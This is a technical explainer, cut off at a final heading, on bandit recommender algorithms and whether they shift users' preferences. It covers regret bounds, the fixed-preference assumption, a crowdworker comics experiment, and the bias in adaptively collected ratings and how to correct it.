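# Do bandit recommenders change what users like? Evidence from experiments with human participants

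## How bandit recommenders choose items, and what counts as a change in taste

A bandit recommender is an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options to show a user, observes a response such as a click or a rating, and uses that response in its next pick. News sites, music services and food-delivery apps use these algorithms to choose headlines, playlists and cuisines. The algorithm has to balance trying options it has little data on against repeating the option that has done best so far. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, because a gambler choosing among several machines with unknown payouts has the same problem. Researchers therefore call the options "arms".

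The standard theory models the user as a slot machine whose payouts vary by chance but whose odds stay the same however often someone pulls the lever. A person's taste may change with repetition. After ten political cartoons in a row, a reader may like the eleventh less than the first, or more. If so, each recommendation alters her taste as well as measuring it, and the mathematical guarantees for these algorithms no longer apply.

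*A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on whether bandit recommenders change what users like. In the study, crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) rated 50 comics each. Discussions of the subject often treat three claims as one. The weakest is that a person's ratings depend on what she saw before. A stronger one is that a bandit algorithm causes a lasting change in her taste. The strongest is that recommenders on commercial platforms do this to large numbers of people. Evidence for the weakest claim does little by itself to support the other two.

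### The bandit problem

The comics experiment used strips from five series, one per genre: family, gag, office, conservative politics and liberal politics. For participants who had a bandit recommender, the algorithm picked a genre in each round, and the participant read one strip from that genre and rated her enjoyment from 1 to 9. In bandit terms, each genre is an arm, each rating is a reward, and the number of rounds, here 50, is the horizon.

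*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets out the problem with $K$ arms and $T$ rounds. In round $t$, the algorithm picks an arm $a_t$ and receives a reward for it. Each arm $a$ has a mean reward $\mu(a)$, which the algorithm has to estimate. For the comics, $\mu(a)$ is this reader's average rating for strips of that genre. The algorithm receives only the chosen arm's reward, so a rating for a gag strip carries no information about how the reader would have rated a family strip at that moment.

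The usual yardstick is regret, the gap between what the best arm would have earned on average and what the chosen arms earned on average:

$$R(T)=\mu^{*}\,T-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(a_t),$$

where $\mu^{*}$ is the mean reward of the best arm. Suppose a reader's true means are 6.5 for family strips, 5.8 for gag strips and something lower for the rest. A run of 40 family strips and 10 gag strips then has a regret of 10 × 0.7 = 7 rating points. Because the formula contains means, a lucky 9 for one gag strip does not reduce it. An algorithm that picked genres at random for ever would lose the same expected amount each round, so its regret would grow in proportion to $T$. Theorists look for algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than that, since the average loss per round then shrinks towards zero.

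### Four selection rules

Liu and colleagues ran four such algorithms. In the formulas below, $\bar\mu_t(k)$ is the average rating of genre $k$ before round $t$, and $n_t(k)$ is the number of ratings in that average.

Epsilon-greedy is the simplest to write down. After one strip from each genre, it picks

$$a_t=\begin{cases}\arg\max_k \bar\mu_t(k) & \text{with probability } 1-\varepsilon\\ \text{a genre at random from all } K & \text{with probability } \varepsilon.\end{cases}$$

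Liu and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 throughout. With a constant $\varepsilon$, the rule never stops making random picks, so regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, avoid this by decreasing $\varepsilon$ roughly as $1/t$. The random picks also ignore past ratings, so a genre with fifty poor ratings is as likely to be picked at random as a genre with two.

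Explore-then-commit separates the two activities in time. It shows the genres in rotation for a fixed number of rounds $m$ and afterwards shows only the winner:

$$a_t=\arg\max_k \bar\mu_{m+1}(k)\quad\text{for all } t>m.$$

The algorithm in the comics experiment explored for $m=\lfloor 0.5\,T^{2/3}\rfloor$ rounds, which is 6 for a 50-round run. It showed one strip from each genre and a second strip from one of them, then used those six ratings to choose the genre for round 7. According to the study's main text, the algorithm kept showing that genre for the rest of the run. However, the formula in the appendix recomputes the average ratings every round, so a string of low ratings could make the algorithm switch to another genre.

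UCB, short for upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to each average for lack of data. After one strip from each genre it picks

$$a_t=\arg\max_k\left[\bar\mu_t(k)+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_t(k)}}\,\right].$$

The bonus shrinks as a genre collects ratings and grows slowly while the genre is not chosen. A genre can therefore rank first because its ratings are good or because it has so few that its true mean could still be high.

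Thompson sampling dates from 1933, when its inventor proposed it for clinical trials. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the possible values of each arm's mean, draws one value from each distribution, and picks the arm with the highest draw. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, explain it for rewards of 0 or 1. Each arm then has a beta distribution with two counts, $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$, that both start at 1; a success adds one to $\alpha_k$, a failure adds one to $\beta_k$, and the rule is

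$$\hat\theta_k\sim\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha_k,\beta_k),\qquad a_t=\arg\max_k\hat\theta_k.$$

In one example, two arms have a thousand trials each, with success rates near 0.6 and 0.4, and a third has five trials with two successes. Thompson sampling picks the 0.6 arm about 82 per cent of the time and the third arm about 18 per cent of the time. It almost never picks the 0.4 arm, because a thousand trials have shown that arm to be worse than the 0.6 arm.

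Ratings from 1 to 9 require nine counts per genre instead of two, so the comics experiment used a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to several categories. All nine counts start at 1, which strongly affects the estimates in a short run. Eight ratings that average 6.5 raise the expected rating only from 5.0 to about 5.7. The experiment's version also differs from textbook Thompson sampling in a way that Russo and colleagues identify as a common misconception. Proper Thompson sampling draws a plausible *mean*, whereas the experiment's version draws a set of probabilities for the nine ratings and then a single simulated *rating* from those probabilities. For example, a reader might always rate one genre 6, and rate another 8 four times in ten and 3 otherwise, for an average of 5. With enough data, proper Thompson sampling settles on the steady genre. The simulated-rating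 version keeps picking the erratic one in about 40 per cent of rounds indefinitely, so its regret in this case keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

### The same history under different rules

A reader has seen nineteen comic strips, and an algorithm is about to choose the twentieth. To keep the figures simple, this example assumes the reader can rate strips in decimals.

| Genre | Ratings so far | Average | UCB bonus | UCB score |
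|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 8 | 6.5 | 0.87 | 7.37 |
| Gag | 2 | 5.8 | 1.73 | 7.53 |
| Each of the other three | 3 | 5.0 | 1.41 | 6.41 |

UCB picks gag, although family has a higher average. If the reader rates the new strip 5, gag's average drops to 5.5 and its bonus to 1.42, for a score of about 6.96. UCB then goes back to family in the next round. Epsilon-greedy picks family with probability 0.92 and each of the other four genres with probability 0.02. It picks the genre with the highest average 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the five genres at random. Thompson sampling could pick any genre, with odds that depend on the individual ratings as well as the averages. A strict explore-then-commit algorithm would have fixed its choice at round 7, regardless of later ratings.

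The example adds the bonus to the raw rating, as the formula in the comics study does. Auer and colleagues' theorem for this bonus applies to rewards between 0 and 1. Rescaling the ratings to that range first gives family a score of 1.55 and gag 2.33, a much wider margin, and would make UCB spread its picks far more evenly over the five genres. The variety a reader gets from UCB therefore depends on how the ratings are scaled as well as on her taste.

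### The fixed-preference assumption

All of this assumes that each arm's reward distribution stays the same over time and does not depend on what the user saw before. Applied to people, this is the fixed-preference assumption. It looks harmless in textbook examples because each round has a new person. In Slivkins's news example, each visitor is an independent draw from the same population, so nobody reads enough headlines to tire of them. Likewise, each patient in a medical trial receives one treatment. The comics experiment, by contrast, has one reader for all 50 rounds. Commercial systems can also serve the same person repeatedly. Yan (2022), in *Bandits for Recommender Systems*, describes how DoorDash, a delivery company, starts each customer's cuisine counts from regional order figures and then updates them with that customer's own orders.

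The guarantee for UCB uses the assumption at an identifiable step. Take rewards between 0 and 1, and suppose that all $n$ rewards from an arm come from one unchanging distribution. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true mean, then gives

$$\Pr\left(|\bar\mu(a)-\mu(a)|\le c(a)\right)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{2}{T^4},\qquad c(a)=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n(a)}}.$$

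The algorithm decides how many samples to take from an arm after looking at earlier samples, which complicates the analysis. Slivkins deals with this by imagining a "reward tape" for each arm, with $T$ cells filled in at random before the first round. The $j$-th time the algorithm picks the arm, it reads the $j$-th cell. The algorithm's choices cannot change what the cells contain, so the bound holds for every arm at every round with high probability.

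The rest is short. If UCB picks arm $a$ over the best arm $a^{*}$, the score of $a$ must be at least as high. The score of $a^{*}$ is at least its true mean, and the score of $a$ exceeds its own true mean by at most $2c(a)$. Hence

$$\mu(a^{*})-\mu(a)\ \le\ 2c(a)=2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n(a)}}.$$

An arm that the algorithm has picked many times cannot be much worse than the best one. Summing the shortfall from the best arm over rounds and arms gives a regret bound of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) proves a bound of the same order for Thompson sampling. Explore-then-commit has a weaker bound of order $T^{2/3}$, up to factors in $K$ and $\log T$.

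The tape argument fails if a reader's taste responds to recommendations. If she enjoys family strips less with each one she reads, somebody could still write the tape in advance, but its cells would not share a mean for the average to approach. If her enjoyment also depends on how long ago she last saw a family strip, or on what came in between, nobody can write the tape in advance, because the contents of a cell depend on the order in which the algorithm reads the tapes.

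Full independence is more than the proof requires. Auer and colleagues show that it suffices if the expected next reward of an arm stays the same whatever rewards that arm has produced so far:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[X_{i,t}\mid X_{i,1},\dots,X_{i,t-1}\right]=\mu_i .$$

This condition allows for noise in the ratings, even if the amount varies from strip to strip, but it rules out a steady decline as a strip is repeated. In their conclusion, they write that they do not know whether their techniques extend to a machine whose state advances each time somebody plays it. Later researchers have built bandit models with changing rewards for such cases.

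An example shows the failure in practice. Suppose one reader rates her first eight family strips 9, 8, 8, 7, 6, 5, 5, 4, and another gives the same ratings in the opposite order. Both average 6.5, but the first reader is losing interest in the genre and the second is starting to like it more. A sensible guess for the ninth rating would be about 4 for the first reader and 9 for the second. None of the four rules uses the order of the ratings. UCB and the greedy rules keep averages and Thompson sampling keeps counts, so each rule treats family strips the same way for both readers.

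The regret theorems are of little use for a session of 50 strips, even if tastes stay fixed. A gap of 0.7 on the rating scale is 0.0875 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a gap of that size, the main term in the bound of Auer and colleagues, $8\ln n/\Delta$, where $n$ is the number of rounds and $\Delta$ is the gap, is about 358 after 50 rounds. The worst possible algorithm, which shows only the inferior genre, would have a regret of 50 × 0.0875, or about 4.4. The assumption that tastes stay fixed still matters in short sessions because the rules use past averages as forecasts, whether or not a theorem guarantees their performance.

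### What "the best arm" means when tastes respond

Regret compares an algorithm's total reward with what the best arm would have earned. When preferences are fixed, the best arm is always the same. But suppose a reader gives a family strip 8 points if the previous strip came from another genre and 5 if it was also a family strip, and gives gag strips 7 and 4 in the same cases. After each strip, the better next choice is the other genre. Fifty family strips in a row earn 8 + 49 × 5 = 253 points and fifty gag strips earn 203, so family is the best single genre. Alternating between the two earns 375. Measured against the best single genre, alternating has a regret of 253 − 375 = −122, which makes no sense as a measure of loss.

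Enjoyment that grows with exposure causes a different difficulty. Suppose a reader rates family strips 6 every time, while her ratings of office strips start at 4 and rise by a tenth of a point with each one she reads. Over 20 rounds, reading only family strips yields 120 points and reading only office strips yields 99. Over 50 rounds, office strips yield more, 322.5 points to 300. An algorithm that samples each genre a few times and compares averages will choose family strips in both cases. Liu and colleagues conclude that when preferences evolve, regret should be measured against an adaptive policy, which may switch between arms as the user changes, rather than against the best fixed arm. Finding the best adaptive policy requires knowing how the user responds to sequences, which a sample average does not show.

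In the office example, the reader first prefers family strips, but after seeing 50 office strips she prefers those. Either preference is a defensible standard for judging the recommendations, and arithmetic cannot determine which to use. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that ordinary engagement measures do not count a change in preference as good or bad in itself. A system that completely changed a person's tastes would score well as long as she stayed engaged.

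### Five things a changed rating can mean

A reader rates office strips 5 at the start and 7 at the end, or the reverse. Very different events can produce the same ratings, so it helps to ask what has changed in the reader before attributing the difference to a recommender.

A recommender may change a listener's taste permanently. For example, someone who never cared for jazz might hear a jazz track in every playlist for three months, then start playing jazz unprompted, and still do so after a week without the playlists. Psychologists have long studied a related effect called mere exposure, in which people come to like something by encountering it repeatedly. How long that liking lasts is a separate question.

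Satiation is a fall in enjoyment from repeated consumption, and it usually passes. Liu and colleagues give the example of a diner who enjoys a recommended restaurant the first time, then enjoys it less each time it is recommended again. By the fourth visit in two weeks, he would rather eat elsewhere. After a week's break, most of his enjoyment will probably have returned, although the speed of recovery varies from person to person and from one good to another.

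A third possibility is preference discovery, where somebody finds out what she already likes. A woman who rarely reads comics rates her first absurd gag strip 5 because she does not quite know what to make of it. By the sixth she has noticed that she likes this sort of humour, and she rates it 7. She was disposed to like it from the start, so a week's break will not undo the rise. Comics leave a lot of room for preference discovery. The experimenters chose them partly because most people have no strong preferences about them beforehand, unlike music, where they feared that recommendations would have little effect. The algorithm also learns what a user likes, and observers can mistake this for a change in the user. Under epsilon-greedy, the share of family strips shown to a reader can rise from a fifth at the start to 92 per cent in later rounds even if her tastes have not changed.

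General boredom lowers ratings for every genre. A participant tired by her forty-fifth strip in half an hour might give a low rating of 4 to a genre she has seen only twice. Satiation with family strips would not stop her from enjoying a gag strip, whereas general boredom calls for a break from reading. An evening off would probably be enough, and a week certainly should be. Liu and colleagues list uncontrolled boredom as a limitation of their experiment, since people seldom read 50 comics in one sitting.

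Finally, the reader may be using the scale differently while her enjoyment stays the same. For example, she might rate the first strip 8, then see a much funnier one and realize she has left little room above 8. From then on, she rates strips as good as the first one 6. The effect of a week's break is hard to predict. If she forgets the earlier strips, she may start again at 8, and if she remembers them, she will keep to her stricter standard. The design of a rating form can also distort how people use the scale. The experimenters made their slider transparent until the participant clicked on it, so that its starting position would not influence the ratings.

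A follow-up after a week would thus distinguish a lasting change in taste from satiation and boredom, but not from discovery, which also persists. A new habit in how people use the rating scale might persist too. The strips within a series also differ in quality, so the tenth office strip may get a higher rating than the first because it is better.

Only some of these changes count as preference drift, which researchers can usefully define as any change over time in how much a person would enjoy a given kind of item, whatever the cause. Satiation and boredom count, even though they are temporary, because the person enjoys the item less while they last. A change in how the person uses the rating scale does not count. Discovery is a borderline case. The woman with the gag strips enjoys them more than she did, but she would have enjoyed them just as much a month earlier if someone had introduced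 her to them properly.

### Induced preference shift

Drift happens without recommenders too. People grow older, elections make political cartoons more interesting, and friends pass on their enthusiasms. To say that a recommender *caused* a shift is to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues build the comparison on policies. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that turns the history of what a user has seen and chosen into the next set of items to show; UCB is one policy, and picking at random is another. Write $u_H^{\pi}$ for the person's preferences at a later time $H$ if she has used policy $\pi$ until then. The induced preference shift of $\pi$ relative to another policy $\pi'$ is the difference between

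$$u_H^{\pi}\quad\text{and}\quad u_H^{\pi'}$$

for the same person with the same starting point.

Suppose a reader's enjoyment of liberal political strips is 5.0 in September and 6.0 in November, after two months with UCB. Her drift is one point. Suppose also that her enjoyment would have reached 5.7 after two months of random picks, because an election was coming, and 5.4 after two months with a recommender that never showed political strips. UCB then induced a shift of 0.3 relative to random picks and 0.6 relative to the recommender without politics. A claim that UCB "shifted her taste" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the alternative. It should also specify when her taste was measured, because if part of the difference is satiation, that part may be large in the last minute of a session and gone a week later.

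The choice of what to compare against is partly a matter of convention. Comparing the reader with her own initial preferences would attribute the whole change to the recommender, including any part caused by the election. Carroll and colleagues propose random recommendations as a baseline to approximate having no recommender, and call the changes under it "natural" preference shifts. This approximation is rough because random recommendations also expose people to things they would never have sought out, which may well change their preferences.

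They also propose a way to express the size of a shift in one number, which works by scoring the items that the person chose under $\pi$ twice, once with the tastes she has under $\pi$ and once with the tastes she would have had under the baseline:

$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\top}u_t^{\pi}-x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{base}}\right].$$

Here $x_t$ describes the item she chose at time $t$, and multiplying it by a set of preferences gives her enjoyment of the item under those preferences. If she chose eight political strips and two family strips, and would rate political strips 7 under $\pi$ and 5 under the baseline, and family strips 5 under $\pi$ and 6 under the baseline, the result is 8 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 14 points. The result leaves out any change in her liking for genres she did not choose, so if a recommender put her off gag strips without ever showing her one, that change would not be counted.

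Researchers can observe a person under only one policy during any given period, so they cannot directly compare her preferences with what they would have been under another. Even under the policy she did experience, they have to infer her preferences from ratings or choices. An experiment can estimate the average induced shift by assigning people to policies at random and comparing the groups. That average can be zero even when individual shifts are large, for example if a policy makes half of its users like political strips much more and the other half like them much less.

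## What ratings collected by a bandit can show about drift

Liu and colleagues tested for drift only among the 78 participants who read the comics in one of two fixed orders. One order rotated through the five genres and the other showed them in blocks of ten, and the average ratings of three genres differed significantly between the two. Another 164 participants had a bandit recommender (40 had UCB, 44 Thompson sampling, 39 explore-then-commit and 41 epsilon-greedy), and 74 "self-selectors" chose the genre of each comic themselves. Liu and colleagues report enjoyment and memory for the bandit and self-selector groups, but do not test whether anyone's taste changed.

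The ratings from the bandit groups can't easily fill this gap, even though each reader rated 50 comics in a known order. The algorithm used a reader's early ratings to choose which comics she rated later, and this creates apparent changes in taste even when her taste stays the same.

### Enjoyment and memory in the bandit groups

After the last comic, participants said whether the sequence had captured their preferences well and whether they preferred to receive recommendations or choose comics themselves. They also saw three comics they had read and said whether they had rated each one 5 or higher.

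| Group | Participants | Mean total of 50 ratings | Sequence captured preferences | Prefer to choose | Correct about own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-selectors | 74 | 319.4 | 81% | 72% | 71% |
| UCB | 40 | 323.7 | 75% | 50% | 70% |
| Thompson sampling | 44 | 312.4 | 73% | 68% | 70% |
| Explore-then-commit | 39 | 324.5 | 77% | 59% | 77% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 41 | 307.6 | 80% | 59% | 70% |
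| Fixed order, rotating | 40 | 316.5 | 78% | 63% | 69% |
| Fixed order, blocks | 38 | 301.6 | 63% | 66% | 58% |

A total of 320 is an average of 6.4 per comic, so the highest and lowest bandit groups differ by about a third of a point per comic. Liu and colleagues did not test the totals for significance. The intervals they label 95% confidence intervals, such as 223 to 424 for UCB, must show the spread across participants rather than uncertainty about the mean. With 40 participants, a confidence interval that wide for a mean would require a standard deviation of more than 300 points, which is impossible for totals between 50 and 450. Read as spread, the intervals imply a standard deviation of about 55 points, or 1.1 per comic. The gap of 17 points between explore-then-commit and epsilon-greedy is then about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance.

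An ordinary significance test would have been valid for these totals. Each algorithm learned from only one participant, so one participant's total did not depend on another's. Liu and colleagues note that commercial recommenders usually draw on other users' histories as well, which makes the rewards depend on one another. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (Praharaj, Chang and Khamaru, 2026) proposes fitting a simulator to a deployed bandit's recorded data and using it to estimate the algorithm's mean reward, with a confidence interval.

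We could learn little about drift even from a precise comparison of totals. Participants with UCB gave 7 points more in total than those with the rotating order. This small difference could mean that people liked the five genres about equally, or that they had strong favourites, which UCB found and then showed until people tired of them.

The study did test the answers about captured preferences, comparing each group with the self-selectors. None of the four bandit groups differed significantly. The only significant difference was for the fixed order with blocks, where 63% felt that the sequence had captured their preferences, compared with 81% of the self-selectors. The reported p-value is below 0.01, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The reported 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.6 to 35.3 percentage points, so it barely excludes zero. A standard two-sided test on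 the counts, 60 of 74 self-selectors against 24 of 38 in the fixed-order group, gives a p-value of about 0.04, which would not be significant after the study's own correction for multiple comparisons. The table also gives the estimated difference as negative and its interval as positive, so at least one of the signs is wrong.

Participants with UCB were the least likely to want to choose for themselves, with 50% preferring to do so compared with 72% of the self-selectors. The study reports no test of this difference. A rough calculation gives a p-value of about 0.02, which is weak evidence because this is the largest difference among six possible comparisons with the self-selectors. The self-selectors had also just spent half an hour choosing comics, which may have influenced their answers.

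Participants in the four bandit groups remembered their ratings correctly 70% to 77% of the time. Participants with the block order did worst, at 58%, but Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between them and the self-selectors. All groups correctly recognized whether they had read a comic about 90% of the time or more. People remembered which comics they had read better than how much they had liked them, which is a reason to collect ratings as people read instead of asking them afterwards whether their taste has changed.

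### Few late ratings for most genres

To see whether a reader's liking for a genre has changed, an analyst needs the reader's ratings of that genre from both early and late in the session. For most genres, the algorithms in the comics study collected few late ratings.

Explore-then-commit is the extreme case because, if it kept to the genre it picked after its 6 exploratory comics, there are no ratings of the other four genres from the last 44 comics.

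After its initial pass through the genres, epsilon-greedy picked at random in a tenth of the remaining 45 rounds, an average of 4.5 random picks, or 0.9 per genre. A genre that never took the lead therefore had about a 40% chance of never appearing again.

UCB should have returned to neglected genres because of its bonus for missing data, but the bonus was small compared with unscaled ratings from 1 to 9. At step 50, a genre with ten ratings has a bonus of

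$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 50}{10}}\approx 0.88$$

points. Rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1 would have had the same effect as a bonus of 7.1 points on the 9-point scale. The small bonus makes first impressions hard to undo. Suppose a reader gives her first office strip a 3. Its bonus never exceeds 2.8 points within 50 rounds, so its score never exceeds 5.8. If another genre's average stays above that, she will not see a second office strip.

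Thompson sampling probably gave readers the most even mix of genres. It starts each genre with nine counts, which still make up 9 of the 19 counts after ten real ratings. Nearly half of the simulated ratings that decide the next pick are then effectively drawn at random from 1 to 9. This makes the algorithm poor at exploiting a known favourite, but it produces more late ratings of the other genres.

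### False changes when tastes are fixed

Collecting more late ratings would solve only part of the problem. Suppose a reader's taste never changes, and she rates any strip in genre A or B either 4 or 6 with equal probability, so her true average for both genres is 5. An algorithm shows her one strip from each genre, then another from the genre she rated higher, choosing at random if they tie. The four possible pairs of first ratings are equally likely.

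| First ratings of A and B | Chosen genre, first rating | Chosen genre, next rating on average | Other genre's only rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 and 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 and 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Average | 5.5 | 5 | 4.5 |

The chosen genre's rating falls from 5.5 to 5 because the algorithm tends to choose a genre when its first rating is high by chance, and the next rating is not inflated in the same way. This is regression to the mean. An analyst who compared first and second ratings would wrongly conclude that the reader was tiring of the genre after a single strip.

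The final averages are also biased downward. The chosen genre has two ratings, with an expected average of 5.25, and the other has one, with an expected value of 4.5. Each genre is equally likely to be chosen, so the expected final average of either is (5.25 + 4.5)/2 = 4.875. This is below the true value of 5, even though every rating was drawn from the same distribution.

With five genres, the false decline can be much larger. Suppose a reader likes all five equally and her ratings within each genre follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of her five first ratings will be, on average, about 1.7 points above her true mean. If an algorithm commits to that genre, her rating of the next strip will be lower by the same amount on average. The largest difference in a genre's average rating between the two fixed orders in the comics study was only 0.57 points.

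The same process can also make a reader's liking seem to grow. If an algorithm returns to a genre whose first rating was low, because of UCB's bonus or a random pick by epsilon-greedy, the next rating will tend to be higher. In the two-genre example, another strip from the genre with the lower first rating would seem to raise the reader's liking from 4.5 to 5. The data would then appear to show satiation with favourites and a mere-exposure effect for disappointing genres, even though the reader's taste had not changed.

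Average ratings can also rise without any change in taste if different readers rate the earlier and later strips. Suppose ten readers always rate family strips 7 and ten others always rate them 4. An algorithm soon stops showing family strips to the second ten. The first family strip then averages 5.5 and the tenth averages 7, because only the ten who rate them 7 saw the tenth. In the comics study, everyone who reached a genre's tenth strip saw the same strip, so differences in strip quality cannot explain a gap between two groups' ratings of it. The groups may still contain different kinds of reader.

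When people choose their own strips, their ratings can fall for the same reason as under a bandit. A person who laughs at an unusually good gag strip may well ask for another, and the next one will probably be less funny.

### The negative bias and its exceptions

In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved a general result that explains the low final average in the two-genre example. If a rule for picking options meets two conditions, the expected sample mean of every option is at or below its true mean, and the two are equal only if the number of samples does not depend on the results. First, if the rule picks an option with a given average, it must also pick that option when its average is higher and everything else is the same. Second, if the rule does not pick an option, that option's results must not affect which of the others it picks.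 Nie and colleagues showed that epsilon-greedy and a version of UCB meet these conditions, and extended the result to Thompson sampling.

The bias comes from an asymmetry between lucky and unlucky starts. A genre with lucky early ratings gets more strips, and the additional ratings pull its average down towards the truth. A genre with unlucky early ratings gets fewer, so its low average remains. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give the size of the bias as

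$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu_k-\mu_k]=-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\mu_k,N_k)}{\mathbb{E}[N_k]},$$

where $\hat\mu_k$ is the average rating of genre $k$ and $N_k$ is its number of ratings. In the two-genre example the covariance is 0.1875 and the expected number of ratings is 1.5, so the bias is −0.125.

The bias is substantial in short runs. Nie and colleagues simulated runs with five options and 20 or 40 rounds, in which a single observation had a standard deviation of 1, and found a bias between −0.27 and −0.37. If similar figures applied to readers whose ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the bias would be roughly −0.4 to −0.55 points on the comics scale.

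Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, analysed UCB in the limit of many rounds. They found that the ratio of the bias to the standard error shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\log T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, unless the option is the single best one. Going from 50 rounds to a million therefore reduces this ratio by less than half. Confidence intervals and tests are affected most when several options tie for best, as they would for a reader who likes two genres equally. More exploration reduces the bias but increases regret. By the same formula, adding UCB's bonus to unscaled ratings, rather than to ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, makes the ratio eight times as large. The formula describes very long runs, so it gives only a rough indication for 50 comics.

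Averages from bandit data can overestimate enjoyment as well as underestimate it, so adding a correction to every average would be a mistake. Shin and colleagues call the earlier result misleading for practitioners because it applies only when the option and the stopping time are fixed in advance. Picking the option with the highest average after looking at the data pushes the estimate upwards, and so does stopping an experiment once results look good. In the comics study, all participants who finished had read 50 comics, so early stopping is a concern only if people who disliked what they saw gave up. But an analyst who asks whether readers tired of their favourite genre has picked that genre by its ratings, so its average may be too high.

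In the two-genre example, the final average is 4.875 for a genre named in advance, 5.25 for the genre the algorithm chose and 4.5 for the one it dropped. *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas, 2020) proves general results about such reversals. In one of its examples, a company tests prototypes and discards those that miss a revenue target. Revenue estimates are too high on average across all possible outcomes, but too low for the prototypes that the company discards.

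Pooling avoids the bias only when thousands of readers share exactly the same fixed taste. The sum of all their ratings of genre A divided by the number of those ratings is then the correct mean, because readers with lucky starts contribute more ratings. But readers' tastes differ, so pooling gives most weight to people who like the genre, because the algorithm shows it to them most often.

### Correcting the estimates

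Nie and colleagues tested two corrections. One is data splitting, which takes two samples at each step and uses one to decide what comes next and the other only to estimate the mean. In the comics experiment, the algorithm would show two family strips each time it picked that genre and would learn only from the first. The ratings of the second strips would then give an unbiased average if tastes were fixed. But the estimate would use only half of the ratings, and the algorithm would make only 25 decisions in a session of 50 comics. Showing strips in pairs would also double the repetition, which is a problem when the question is whether repetition changes taste.

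Their other correction finds the means that make the observed ratings most likely, given the algorithm's sequence of choices. In their simulations with up to 40 rounds, it removed more than 80% of the bias. The experimenter must know exactly how the algorithm works and add random noise to its decisions while collecting the data. Neither method can correct data already collected without these changes.

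Both methods also assume that the mean they estimate is constant, whereas a model of drift has to include at least a separate effect for repetition. Such a model can in principle be fitted to bandit data, because the algorithm's choices depend only on ratings that the analyst can see and on random numbers unrelated to taste. In the two-genre example, an analyst who knew that ratings were 4 or 6 by chance would expect a 5 on average after a 6 and would not mistake the drop for satiation. In practice she has to estimate how much of a high rating is luck, how much readers differ and how good each strip is, mostly from genres with one or two ratings. If she gets this wrong, some of the luck will look like drift. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) shows that LinUCB, a standard bandit algorithm that uses information about the user or the situation, may never settle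 into stable behaviour if the model of outcomes is wrong, which can make the usual inferences invalid.

Weighting by selection probabilities needs no model of taste. If the algorithm picks genre $z$ in round $t$ with a known probability $e_t(z)$, the analyst divides the rating $Y_t$ by that probability when the genre comes up and enters zero when it does not:

$$\hat Y_t(z)=\frac{\mathbb{1}(Z_t=z)}{e_t(z)}\,Y_t,$$

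where $Z_t$ is the genre shown. Under epsilon-greedy with five genres, a genre that is not in the lead has a probability of 0.02. If a reader's enjoyment of it is 5, the formula gives 250 in 2% of cases and 0 in the rest, which averages to 5. A genre no longer counts for less because it had an unlucky start.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments*, prove that this estimate is unbiased even when the people or items in an experiment change over time. They require every option to have a probability strictly between 0 and 1 in every round, and they assume that an outcome depends only on the current assignment. If each comic counts as one unit, their theorem allows for general boredom that grows with time, but not for satiation with a genre, which depends on earlier comics. When earlier comics do matter, the weighted average at round 40 estimates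 how much readers would enjoy a family strip after the 39 comics that the algorithm has shown them. An experimenter could compare this estimate with the same estimate for readers who had random recommendations.

Weighting makes the estimate much less precise. With a probability of 0.02 and a true enjoyment of 5, the weighted value has a standard deviation of about 35 points, so an average at one round would need more than 50,000 readers to reach a standard error of 0.15. Li and Zhao also analyse an augmented version, which starts from a prediction of the rating and applies the weight only to the prediction error. If the predictions were correct on average and the errors had a standard deviation of 1.5, about 5,000 readers would be enough. Nie and colleagues found that in short simulations with epsilon-greedy, weighting removed the bias but produced a mean squared error 2.4 to 4 times that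 of the uncorrected average. In *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (2019), Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues reduce this problem by adjusting the weights so that a few rare picks do not dominate the estimate.

Weighting is impossible for standard UCB. Given the ratings so far, UCB always picks the genre with the highest score, so that genre has a probability of 1 and the other four have a probability of 0. No weight can recover a rating that the reader had no chance of giving. Explore-then-commit has the same problem. Weighting is possible for epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling, although for Thompson sampling the experimenter has to calculate the probabilities by simulation. To make weighting possible for UCB, an experimenter could replace its choice with a random genre in one round out of five, chosen at random, which would give every genre at least a 4%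 chance in every round. This would be a modified UCB, but a recommender with some random exploration is still worth studying.

### Experiments that could measure drift

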